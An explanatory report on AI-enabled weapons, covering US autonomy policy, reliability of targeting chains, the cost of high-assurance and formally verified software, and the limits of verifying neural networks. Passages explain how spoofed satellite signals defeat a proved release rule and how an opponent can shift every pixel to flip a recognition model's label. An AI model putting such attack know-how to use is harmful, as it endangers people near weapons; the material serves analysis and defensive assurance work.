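# Reliability and cost of AI-enabled weapons in open-ended operational environments

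## What is an AI-enabled weapon, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which a learned model helps find, identify, choose or engage targets. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, such as many thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, whereas older software follows rules that programmers wrote. The term covers both a small drone that steers itself onto a truck and software at a headquarters that proposes targets to officers but never fires anything.

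Armed forces want such weapons partly for speed and partly because radio links fail in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says weapons that find and attack targets without manual control could operate where an opponent has degraded or cut communications. US Department of Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, a count that includes far more than weapons (*Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026).

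Concern that these weapons might fail in ways their users did not foresee predates most of the weapons. Scharre (2016) examined the problem in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, when weapons that choose their own targets hardly existed. Scharre set aside law and ethics and asked what happens when a weapon that works under most conditions fails. Scharre concluded that a person who approves each attack acts as a natural fail-safe. Without that person, a fault can repeat until the weapon runs out of ammunition, and it can appear in every copy of the weapon at once. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a paper on accidents with such weapons the same year. Its researcher John Borrie had already discussed catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a UNIDIR conference in 2014, in a talk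 Scharre cites.

### From sensor to strike

An attack has six steps. A sensor picks up an object (detect), and a person or a program works out what it is (identify). One of the identified objects becomes the target (choose). Someone with authority permits the attack (approve), the weapon fires or flies at the target (engage), and afterwards someone checks what it hit and decides whether to strike again (assess). Armed forces divide and name the steps differently, but the order is much the same everywhere.

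Learned components suit the second step best, since telling a truck from a tank in a video frame is an ordinary image-recognition task. They also help with detecting targets, ranking them, and steering a weapon in its last seconds of flight. Approval is the contested step. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The statement appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on the revised US targeting doctrine. The doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it.

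Three examples show how differently people and machines can share the six steps. The first is the close-in defence gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx. Its radar detects an approaching object, its computer compares the object's speed and course with criteria the crew has set, and the gun fires without waiting for an order, because a missile that close leaves only seconds to respond. Navies have had such guns since the 1970s, long before modern machine learning. Written rules are enough to run them, so a weapon can be autonomous without any learned component.

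The second is an attack drone with terminal guidance. A pilot flies it by video, finds a truck and marks it on the screen. Jamming may break the video link near the truck. From there, a learned vision model keeps the truck in the centre of the picture and steers the drone into it.

The third is the Maven Smart System, targeting software for staff officers. It grew out of Maven, a project the Pentagon set up in 2017. According to GAO, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, so that commands can locate objects and analysts can turn to unusual activity in near real time. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, puts such detections on a shared map with other intelligence. Officers use it to review detections, propose targets and match each target with a weapon that could reach it. The software carries no weapon, and a wrong label does harm only when people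 or other systems act on it.

| Step | Ship's close-in gun | Drone with terminal guidance | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar and written rules | Pilot, on video | Learned models, on imagery |
| Identify | Written rules on speed and course | Pilot | Learned models, then analysts |
| Choose | Written rules | Pilot | Officers, with software support |
| Approve | Crew, in advance, by switching on automatic mode | Pilot or commander | Commander |
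| Engage | Gun, automatically | Learned model steers the last stretch | A separate weapon |
| Assess | Radar | People, often with another drone's video | Officers and analysts |

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the software is. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous systems are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

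A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An order to destroy a particular column of tanks on the road therefore leaves the weapon semi-autonomous, while an order to destroy any tank of a certain type in the valley makes it autonomous, even if the drone, camera and software are identical.

By these definitions, the ship's gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The drone is semi-autonomous, even though nobody is steering it when it hits, because the glossary expressly allows terminal guidance onto a target that an operator has selected. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which on a plain reading excludes software that only advises, even when strikes begin with its advice.

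Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how people use it. Under the Department of Defense directive, a "fire and forget" missile that locks on only after launch is still semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. That condition is easy to meet over an empty stretch of sea, but in a busy harbour the procedures may not be enough, and the seeker then in effect selects the target.

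People often describe the same distinctions by the human's place in a "loop". In Scharre's version, a machine with a human in the loop stops after each task and waits for approval; with a human on the loop, it continues unless someone stops it; with a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though it is often misread that way. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding.

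These definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed an update of the directive. The 2023 wording remains the latest that the Pentagon has made public. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update would bring risks for US servicemembers, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

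### Reliability, safety, security and assurance

None of these categories indicates how well a weapon works. Engineers describe that in terms of reliability, the probability that a system does what its users require of it for a stated time under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability has meaning only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. A weapon's operational envelope is the conditions (place, weather, targets, time, radio links) for which it has been tested and approved. A recognition model that labels 95% of test pictures correctly has shown a capability, but that result doesn't establish that the weapon using it will perform properly on repeated missions, in winter and under jamming.

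Failure is harder to define for a weapon than for a pump, whose maker can usually leave sabotage out of the failure figures. The Department of Defense directive counts jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. It also recognizes that a weapon can fail either by not engaging a target it should have engaged or by using force against people or objects that its commanders did not intend to attack, which the directive calls an unintended engagement. Designers can reduce either error by accepting more of the other. For example, a weapon that attacks only when its model is nearly certain will spare more bystanders but also let more tanks pass. The directive therefore calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission,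 and notes that this does not mean never engaging.

Holding fire can be the correct result. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive requires it to break off or get more input from the operator. Pan and colleagues similarly consider AI systems in general to be behaving reliably when they detect that they lack support for a conclusion and pass the case to a human.

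Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people and things that the user did not mean to harm. Security is resistance to deliberate interference. Both are distinct from reliability. A missile that homes on the hottest object in view, and does so correctly in 99 launches out of 100, is 99% reliable by its specification. If the crew launches it at a tank with a cold engine while a bus is idling nearby, it will hit the bus just as reliably. The missile will have worked as specified, but the specification did not describe what the crew wanted. Scharre calls this trait of automated systems "brittleness", meaning that they do exactly what their programming prescribes, whether or not it suits the situation. A missile with a dead battery poses no danger to the bus, but it is useless. If trials on a quiet test range measure a drone's reliability but not its security, the drone may pass them all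 and then fly off course the first time an opponent broadcasts a false satellite-navigation signal.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's behaviour. A weapon can be reliable without assurance if it would perform well but nobody can show this. For a commander who must decide quickly whether to use it, such a weapon is not much better than one known to be doubtful. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence about an AI system holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, and a change to the model or the tools around it calls for new tests of whatever it affects. An army that retrains its drones' vision model every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage therefore loses part of its evidence each time.

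### Bounded and open-ended environments

How hard it is to gather that evidence depends on where the weapon will operate. Scharre points out that the same self-driving car is more hazardous on streets full of pedestrians than on a closed track. The military counterpart of the car on the closed track is a ship's gun at sea. Few things fly fast and low straight at a warship, and the crew knows roughly what else is in the area and can switch off the gun's automatic mode when a friendly helicopter approaches. Engineers can therefore list most of the situations the gun will meet and test a fair share of them.

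An open-ended environment, such as a town, is one where nobody can list every possible situation in advance and an opponent may change the conditions. Civilians drive pick-up trucks like those fighters use. Soldiers surrender, carry their wounded, or park a vehicle under a market awning. The other side puts out inflatable tanks, covers real ones with branches, and uses more of whichever disguise works. Testing a system on a thousand such scenes does not guarantee that it will handle the next one. The officials who build these systems are aware of this gap. When GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

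An operational envelope is the set of conditions within which a weapon is allowed to operate. A commander might allow a weapon to attack only armoured vehicles, only in one valley from which civilians have left, and only for the next two hours. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in such narrow cases, for example undersea or against military vehicles where no civilians were present. But the conditions may change while the weapon is in use, because the opponent can affect them and refugees may enter the valley in the second hour.

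When no one predicts a failure, a human has to correct it after it starts. Scharre calls the harm a system could do before that correction its "damage potential". It grows with the hazard of the task and the length of the delay. Suppose a faulty weapon begins a new engagement every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to notice the fault, understand it and shut the weapon down. By then the weapon has begun about six wrong engagements. If forty weapons run the same software and meet the same conditions, the total is about 240. A rare fault in an autonomous weapon can therefore matter more than a frequent fault in a weapon that waits for approval before every shot, at least if the person approving checks each one.

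### Multiplying the steps

Since an attack is a chain of steps, its reliability depends on all of them. The standard rule for components in series, known as Lusser's law, is that the reliability of the whole equals the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each of the five steps other than human approval has a reliability of 0.95, their combined reliability is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The sequence therefore fails almost once in four attempts, even though each step fails only once in twenty. To raise the sequence's reliability to 0.95, engineers would have to raise every step's to about 0.99 by removing four fifths of the failures at each.

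The rule assumes that the steps fail independently, but in the field they often do not. Fog that hides a vehicle from the detector also degrades the image used by the model that identifies it. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all five steps failed on the same occasions, and 75% of the time if no two ever failed together. The product of 0.77 is therefore near the low end of the possible range for a plain chain.

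For backups, assuming that failures are independent causes a much larger error in the opposite direction. If two sensors each miss a target once in 20 attempts and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in 400. If the same fog blinds both, they will both miss it once in 20. Two drones with the same vision model are poor checks on each other for the same reason. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they therefore warn against simply multiplying probabilities.

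Failures can also arise between steps that each work as designed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it; no single component appears to have failed. A targeting chain can fail in the same way when one program passes an old position or an uncertain label to the next as if it were current or certain. The product also counts all failures alike. Of the 23 failed attempts in 100, some may be missed tanks and some may be strikes on ambulances, so judging the weapon's safety requires a separate count of unintended engagements.

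## Why is high-assurance military software so expensive?

Much of an AI-enabled weapon is conventional software that programmers wrote line by line, such as the arming logic, the radio link, and the check that the weapon is inside its approved area. Engineers know how to make such code very reliable and how to demonstrate that it is. Software built to this standard, called high-assurance software, costs several times as much as ordinary software, and most of the extra money goes to producing evidence that it is reliable. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked with Airbus Helicopters on the avionics software of the NH90 military helicopter, report that the legally binding certification process accounts for most of the software's development effort and cost.

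### What the money buys

A programmer could write a few lines of code to stop an armed drone from releasing its weapon outside an approved area. To show that the code works, engineers first have to write precise requirements for how accurately the drone must know its position, how old a position reading may be, how fast the code must run, and what the drone does if it cannot determine its position. Mission experts and software experts have to agree on every requirement.

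Engineers then link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, the code that implements it, and the tests that exercise that code. These links, called traceability, expose unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Changes are expensive because engineers must follow the links to everything a change affects, then review and test all of it again. They would have to do this if, for example, commanders later wanted to redraw the area during flight. For the most critical software, someone other than the person who did the work must do much of this checking.

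Suppose the drone may release only if the operator has armed the weapon, the seeker has locked onto the target, and the drone is inside the area. One test with all three conditions true and another with the weapon unarmed would check that the program can both issue and withhold the release command, but both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the area check. To catch that mistake, testers start with all three conditions true, then make one false at a time while keeping the others true, which takes four tests. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions the numbers are 11 and 1,024, so critical projects use the one-at-a-time method, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage.

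Thorough tests still miss defects. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites studies that found defects in code that tests had already run, but not in the precise way that exposed them.

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Engineers write the specification in formal logic and then prove, with a program that checks each step, that the code can do nothing the specification does not allow:

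behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

If the specification never permits a release outside the area, then neither does the code. An experiment with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, suggests how much proving that code meets its specification can reduce bugs. According to the National Academies, researchers fed randomly generated programs to several compilers and found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones. In CompCert, a compiler whose core has been proved correct, they found only a handful, all in parts that the proof did not cover.

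### The levels of DO-178C

Few projects could afford full assurance work on every line of code. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, therefore assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Military projects often use the standard too. It sets 71 objectives at level A (the strictest), 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires an independent check on 30 of its objectives, against 18 at level B.

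| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover | Lines per programmer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | Each condition's separate effect on a decision | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Both outcomes of every decision | 8–20 |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement | 15–40 |
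| D | Minor: slight reduction in safety | Requirements only | 25–64 |
| E | None | Nothing | No figure |

The daily figures come from an aviation report on flight-critical radios, as relayed in betterembsw's engineering blog post *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018). They describe industry experience under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. At those rates, and with 220 working days a year, 100,000 lines of code would take about 38 to 150 person-years at level A and 7 to 18 at level D.

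By the daily figures, level B takes about three times as much work as level D, but Solcept, an engineering firm that collects such estimates on its blog, lists two by a consultant that put the difference at only 30% to 50%. Solcept also says that the "industry averages" in a Rockwell Collins report on radio certification, apparently the same report, have no known source. The estimates may differ partly because they start from different baselines. In one of the consultant's estimates, the total rises nearly sixfold from basic development to level B, but ordinary practices such as written requirements and systematic tests more than triple it before any certification begins. A developer without these practices therefore faces a far larger increase than one who already follows them. Estimates for a single project are also uncertain. *Applying COCOMO II for a DO-178C Safety-Critical Software Effort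 Estimation* (Santos and Ferreira, 2019) applied a standard cost model to a level A project, and the estimate differed from the actual effort by 40%.

DO-178C's severity scale also fits weapons imperfectly, because its categories describe harm to an aircraft and the people aboard. Software that guides a bomb onto the wrong building harms neither, so a military that borrows the standard has to decide for itself how severe an unintended engagement is.

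### What the proof of a small kernel cost

The best-known figures on the effort needed to prove software correct come from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group, completed the first proof of seL4's code in 2009. Its *Proof Statistics* lists 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them covered by the proof, and 200,000 lines of proof. Design, documentation, coding and proof took about 25 person-years. The group found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects and 144 while proving the code. More extensive testing would probably have caught some of those 144.

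Published costs for this kernel range from about $400 to $700 a line because they include different work. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gets $700 by dividing the cost of all 25 person-years by roughly 10,000 lines, which implies about $280,000 per person-year. Only about 12 of those years went into verifying the kernel itself, at less than $350 a line. Most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and some went into models that the team abandoned. Heiser's *Can Truly Dependable Systems Be Affordable?* (2013) gives $400. A 2016 post on his blog microkerneldude, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, explains that this figure covers design, coding and proof but excludes the one-off investment in tools and proof libraries. A contractor starting from nothing should therefore expect a cost nearer $700. Klein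 estimated that the same team could repeat the job for about $230 a line.

For comparison, Heiser puts the cost of ordinary software at $100 to $200 a line, with one to five faults left in every 1,000 lines. He puts conventional high-assurance software at $1,000 a line. That figure is a rule of thumb for the upper levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. At level 6 of 7, developers must specify and prove the design formally, but they use testing and inspection to check that the code matches it. Klein concedes that the comparison with seL4 is not entirely fair, because proof is only one part of certification.

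The 2016 post bases the rule of thumb on a single estimate, which the software company Green Hills made about ten years earlier for its own high-assurance microkernel. That estimate covered everything from design to certification. Klein and Heiser both worked on seL4, so they had reason to present proof as good value. None of these prices are adjusted for inflation. They are good enough to show that high-assurance code costs several times more than ordinary code, but not for a contractor to base a bid on.

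Better records exist for LOCK, an older secure operating system developed under a US government contract. Its developers logged their hours from 1987 to 1992, and later turned the system into the Standard Mail Guard, which controlled the flow of mail between networks. They aimed for class A1, the top class in the Pentagon's security criteria at the time, which required formal specifications and proofs. The formal work added about 58% to the development cost of the security-critical software. That is far less than the gap between $150 and $1,000 a line, but it came on top of the cost of development that was already careful.

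For that money, the formal work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. It was less useful on the Mail Guard, where only 14% of all the flaws detected were of a kind that formal methods could reveal. The formal team found 19% of all the flaws there, so its members must have found some just by examining the system closely.

### Proving only the critical part

These prices matter most when a designer decides how much of a system needs the higher level. Suppose a weapon has one million lines of code. At $150 a line, ordinary development costs $150 million. At $1,000 a line, the same code costs $1 billion. If only 5% needs high assurance, the bill is:

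50,000 × $1,000 + 950,000 × $150 = $192.5 million

That is $807.5 million less than building all of the code to high assurance, and only $42.5 million more than building none of it that way. Each additional percentage point of code moved to the higher level adds $8.5 million.

At Heiser's fault rates, however, the 950,000 ordinary lines would still contain between 950 and 4,750 faults. The saving is sound only if none of these faults can affect the critical 50,000 lines. A bug in the map display, for example, must not be able to overwrite the memory that records whether the weapon is armed. The National Academies make the same point about an online shop, where advertising software needs less rigour than billing software only if whatever separates the two is dependable.

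A kernel like seL4 keeps trusted and untrusted software apart. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy and must never let information pass between them. Copies of Linux do most of the work, each with around a million lines of code that nobody has to trust. The only trusted code above the kernel is a program of about 2,000 lines. When the user changes networks, this program shuts down the old copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy that can reach only the new network. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later applied the same principle to an unmanned helicopter, which kept flying under cyber attack.

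Separation also makes larger proofs conceivable. According to Heiser's 2016 post, the effort of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the code. If 10,000 lines take 12 person-years, a million lines in one piece would take 10,000 times as much, or 120,000 person-years. A hundred separate pieces of 10,000 lines each would take 1,200 person-years. Engineers would still have to combine the hundred proofs into one proof of the whole system, and in 2013 Heiser called this the big challenge.

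### The F-35's software

The F-35 fighter's software has more than 20 million lines of code, according to a Bloomberg report that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarized in March 2026. Twenty million lines would cost $3 billion at the ordinary rate given above and $20 billion at the higher one.

The Pentagon is upgrading the F-35 in two linked efforts. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) replaces the main computers, memory and displays, and their software. Block 4 uses the new equipment to add weapons, better radar functions and other capabilities. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost of TR-3 at $1.9 billion and its delay at about three years. The cost estimate for Block 4 had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and in September 2025 the Pentagon was still working on a newer one. By then it had dropped some of the planned capabilities and expected to finish the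 rest in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the original date for all of them. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of TR-3.

*F-35 Lightning II*, the annual assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that no new combat capability reached the fleet in the year to September 2025. By the end of that year, the services had accepted 158 aircraft with the new TR-3 computers, but none was ready for combat. To make the computers stable enough for delivery, the developers had switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had.

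The last planned software version for the older computers, 30R08, did no better. The developers planned three iterations and needed at least thirteen. They meant to release it in March 2023, but it was still not in the field two and a half years later. During the year testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the test office took as a sign that the developers had not retested enough after each change. The office described 30R08 as "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of the year. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) mistakenly applied the phrase to TR-3.

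When the mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to restart them in flight. The test office warns that this could have severe consequences in combat. Official reliability figures leave out many of these restarts because the maintenance system cannot log them automatically and pilots have often failed to report them.

According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time in which an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share in which it could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 drop to new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays, but also cited scarce parts and corrosion.

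The F-35 is weak evidence that assurance itself is expensive. GAO attributed the growth in Block 4's cost to a wider scope, delays, upgrades to laboratories and tests, and the lack of a sound business case. Immature hardware also delayed TR-3. The thirteen iterations are evidence of how much a project can lose when it finds faults late. A developer that saves money on requirements and repeat tests may then spend years fixing faults and redoing flight tests.

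The F-35 is also not unusually slow for a major Pentagon programme. The average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years in GAO's 2026 review of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes, Military Times reported.

### Is the price falling?

The National Academies committee thinks proving software correct has become practical. It concluded in 2025 that developers can now write "larger and larger components" with a formal specification and verify that the code meets it. Its largest example is iFACTS, a British air traffic control system with 250,000 lines of code. In the 1990s, the proof tool for the same programming language could take hours or days on a single subprogram. On iFACTS, which went into service in 2011, the tool proved more than 150,000 conditions in about three hours.

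In 2024, Amazon's cloud division replaced the program that decides who may access customers' data with a formally verified version, which answers requests three times as fast. Its engineers wanted proof partly so that they could change the program quickly and show each time that it still met the old specification. This kind of check is aimed at a problem that F-35 testers kept finding, in which an update breaks something that used to work. It would help only in components that have a formal specification, and software written without proof in mind is hard to verify afterwards.

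The successes the committee cites were the work of specialists over a long time, most of whom had a doctorate in the field or were working toward one. The programs were critical and heavily used, and most were fairly small. The committee hypothesizes that today's tools would significantly reduce the effort of building another iFACTS. Proofs also need upkeep. The seL4 proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million, partly because the team has proved more properties and added features.

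Cheaper measures can remove whole classes of faults without a full proof. Languages such as Rust stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch. These errors cause about 70% of the security vulnerabilities in some large products. The committee reports that as Google wrote more of its new Android code in such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years.

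The Pentagon's draft strategy for formal methods builds on this idea of partial measures. The Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the strategy, and Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, presented it in slides marked "pre-decisional" in May. The draft has five levels that a programme could climb one at a time:

1. The contractor supplies a description of the system's structure that a tool has extracted from the actual code.
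2. Tools describe every valid input at every interface.
3. The contractor certifies that the software is free of memory errors.
4. The contractor models the system and proves stated properties of it.
5. The contractor specifies the correct behaviour in full and proves security against defined threats.

Shull lists over 20 successful transfers of DARPA's methods to acquisition programmes and cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. The slides give no price per line of code. Shull calls the belief that formal methods are prohibitively expensive one of the "misconceptions" that hold back adoption, yet the first of the strategy's three tasks is to find out what the methods cost in defence work. The pilot projects that should supply the data run until 2028, so the main evidence for the claim that proof has become affordable for weapons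 is not yet available.

AI could change these costs more than any programming language, but the Pentagon's rules limit its effect on written code for now. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages the use of AI in software development but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Such code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function, and developers stay accountable for the result.

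Under those rules, AI saves money mainly on ordinary development, which is the cheaper part of the job. If AI cut that cost from $150 a line to nothing and the cost of checking stayed the same, a line of high-assurance code would still cost about $850, down from $1,000. The real saving may be larger because AI can also help with tests and reviews, but a person still has to understand and approve each critical change, and people don't read faster when there is more code to review.

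Proof is a better candidate for savings than code. Somebody has to find out whether code written by a model is right, but a small program can check every step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. In 2016 Heiser attributed the high cost of verification to labour, because people had written almost all of the seL4 proofs by hand. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the largest part of that cost should fall a great deal. Someone must still state what the software should do and what it may assume about the world. The National Academies suggest that AI could help to turn written requirements into formal ones, but a person must still judge whether the formal version matches what the commander meant.

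### What a proof leaves open

Proving that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. The National Academies give the example of a service specified to read a line of input and execute it. Engineers can prove that the service does this, but the proof does not establish whether a program should execute input from an unknown sender. The Mail Guard records suggest that such gaps are common, since 86% of the flaws detected there were of kinds that the formal work could not reveal.

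A proof also depends on a model of the hardware and the surroundings. When Klein described seL4, its proof depended on the processor, the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions being correct. Later work proved that the translation into machine code was correct, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Some attacks exploit behaviour that the model leaves out. For example, an attacker can work out the key from how long each calculation takes, even if the encryption program carries out its algorithm correctly.

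For the drone and its approved area, the dependence on a model is easy to write down. Let *p* be the drone's true position, *q* the position its navigation system reports, and *e* the largest error that the engineers assume. The program permits release only if *q* is inside the area and more than *e* from the boundary. It follows that

if |*p* − *q*| ≤ *e*, then *p* is inside the area whenever the drone releases.

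Engineers could prove that the code obeys this rule for every possible input. But if *e* is 30 metres and an opponent's false satellite signals shift the reported position by two kilometres, the condition no longer holds. The drone may then release its weapon over a village even though its software runs exactly as proved. A second, independent way of measuring position would help only if the opponent could not deceive both.

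Engineers can define "inside the area" for this drone, but nobody can write a comparable definition of what a tank looks like in every picture a camera might take. The learned component that identifies the target therefore has no specification against which engineers could prove it correct.

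## Can the same assurance be had for a learned component?

A learned component can be given only part of the same assurance. Engineers can prove some of its properties and surround it with ordinary software that keeps it within limits. Without a specification, however, they cannot prove that it identifies targets correctly.

### Why the usual methods stop working

Assurance of written code begins with a requirement, and for a recognition model the natural one is "report a tank when the picture shows a tank". But the model receives only numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, and no known formula picks out the combinations that show a tank. A description in words helps little, because grass may hide a tank's tracks, a tarpaulin may hide its turret, and some self-propelled howitzers also have tracks, a turret and a gun. Developers therefore use labelled pictures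 instead of a definition and train the model until its answers mostly match the labels, which give the right answer only for those pictures.

Reviewers also have little to trace in the code of a learned component, which is usually a neural network. The code is a short routine that multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero and passes everything on to the next layer. The same routine could recognize tanks or cats, depending on the weights, which come from training. According to the National Academies, design and code reviews may therefore give little evidence about whether such a component is safe.

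The coverage targets of DO-178C also lose most of their meaning. Every picture passes through the same routine, so a single test picture can execute every line of it. Testers could instead measure coverage of the neurons, the small units that each compute one of these sums and are either on (positive) or off (zero). But a network of only 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Switching the neurons one at a time, as testers do with the conditions in written code, would not help because no requirement applies to any single neuron.

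A test result is also worth less if it does not hold for similar inputs, and the National Academies note that a small change in a network's input can have a large effect on its output. Simple arithmetic explains how. Suppose the score for "tank" is the sum of the 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, multiplied by weights with an average size of 0.001. Now change every value by 1/255, a step too faint to see, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

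150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the score for "tank" was 0.5 higher than the score for "truck", the label changes to "truck". Random noise seldom shifts every pixel in the direction that favors this error, but an opponent can work out that direction for each pixel.

### Proving properties of a network

Some networks have requirements that engineers can write down. The classic example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. One sensible requirement is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving such requirements and tested it on these networks, which were about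 ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

A tiny network is enough to show how such proofs work. Let *a* and *b* be inputs between 0 and 1, and let two neurons compute

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The quick method finds a range for each neuron separately. Each can reach 1, so the method can only show that their sum, *y*, is at most 2, which is not enough. But the two neurons are never on together. If the engineer splits the problem into the case where *a* is at least *b* and the case where *a* is less than *b*, one neuron is off in each case, so *y* is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

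Many current tools do this on a large scale. They compute the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, then split the problem into cases wherever a neuron could be either on or off, until they prove the property or find an input that violates it. Each split can double the number of cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributed the limit on the size of network these methods could handle to this exponential growth.

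That limit has moved a long way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases in under two minutes each. In the original work, some cases took days and others never finished. The tools found that the network broke the requirement in 47 of the 186 cases.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters (mostly weights), more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 of its properties. These were of a different kind, however. Since nobody can define the objects in the pictures, the tools prove only that the label stays the same near one particular picture *x*:

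if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*, then label(x′) = label(x)

Engineers call this local robustness. It uses a person's label for *x* in place of the missing definition, and it covers only the small region around that picture. A picture of the tank from the other side needs its own proof.

The winning tool's results on five of the competition's problems were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
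|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | About 13,000 each | Advice meets written requirements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | Distance is right in generated pictures | 8 | 12 | 1 |
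| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

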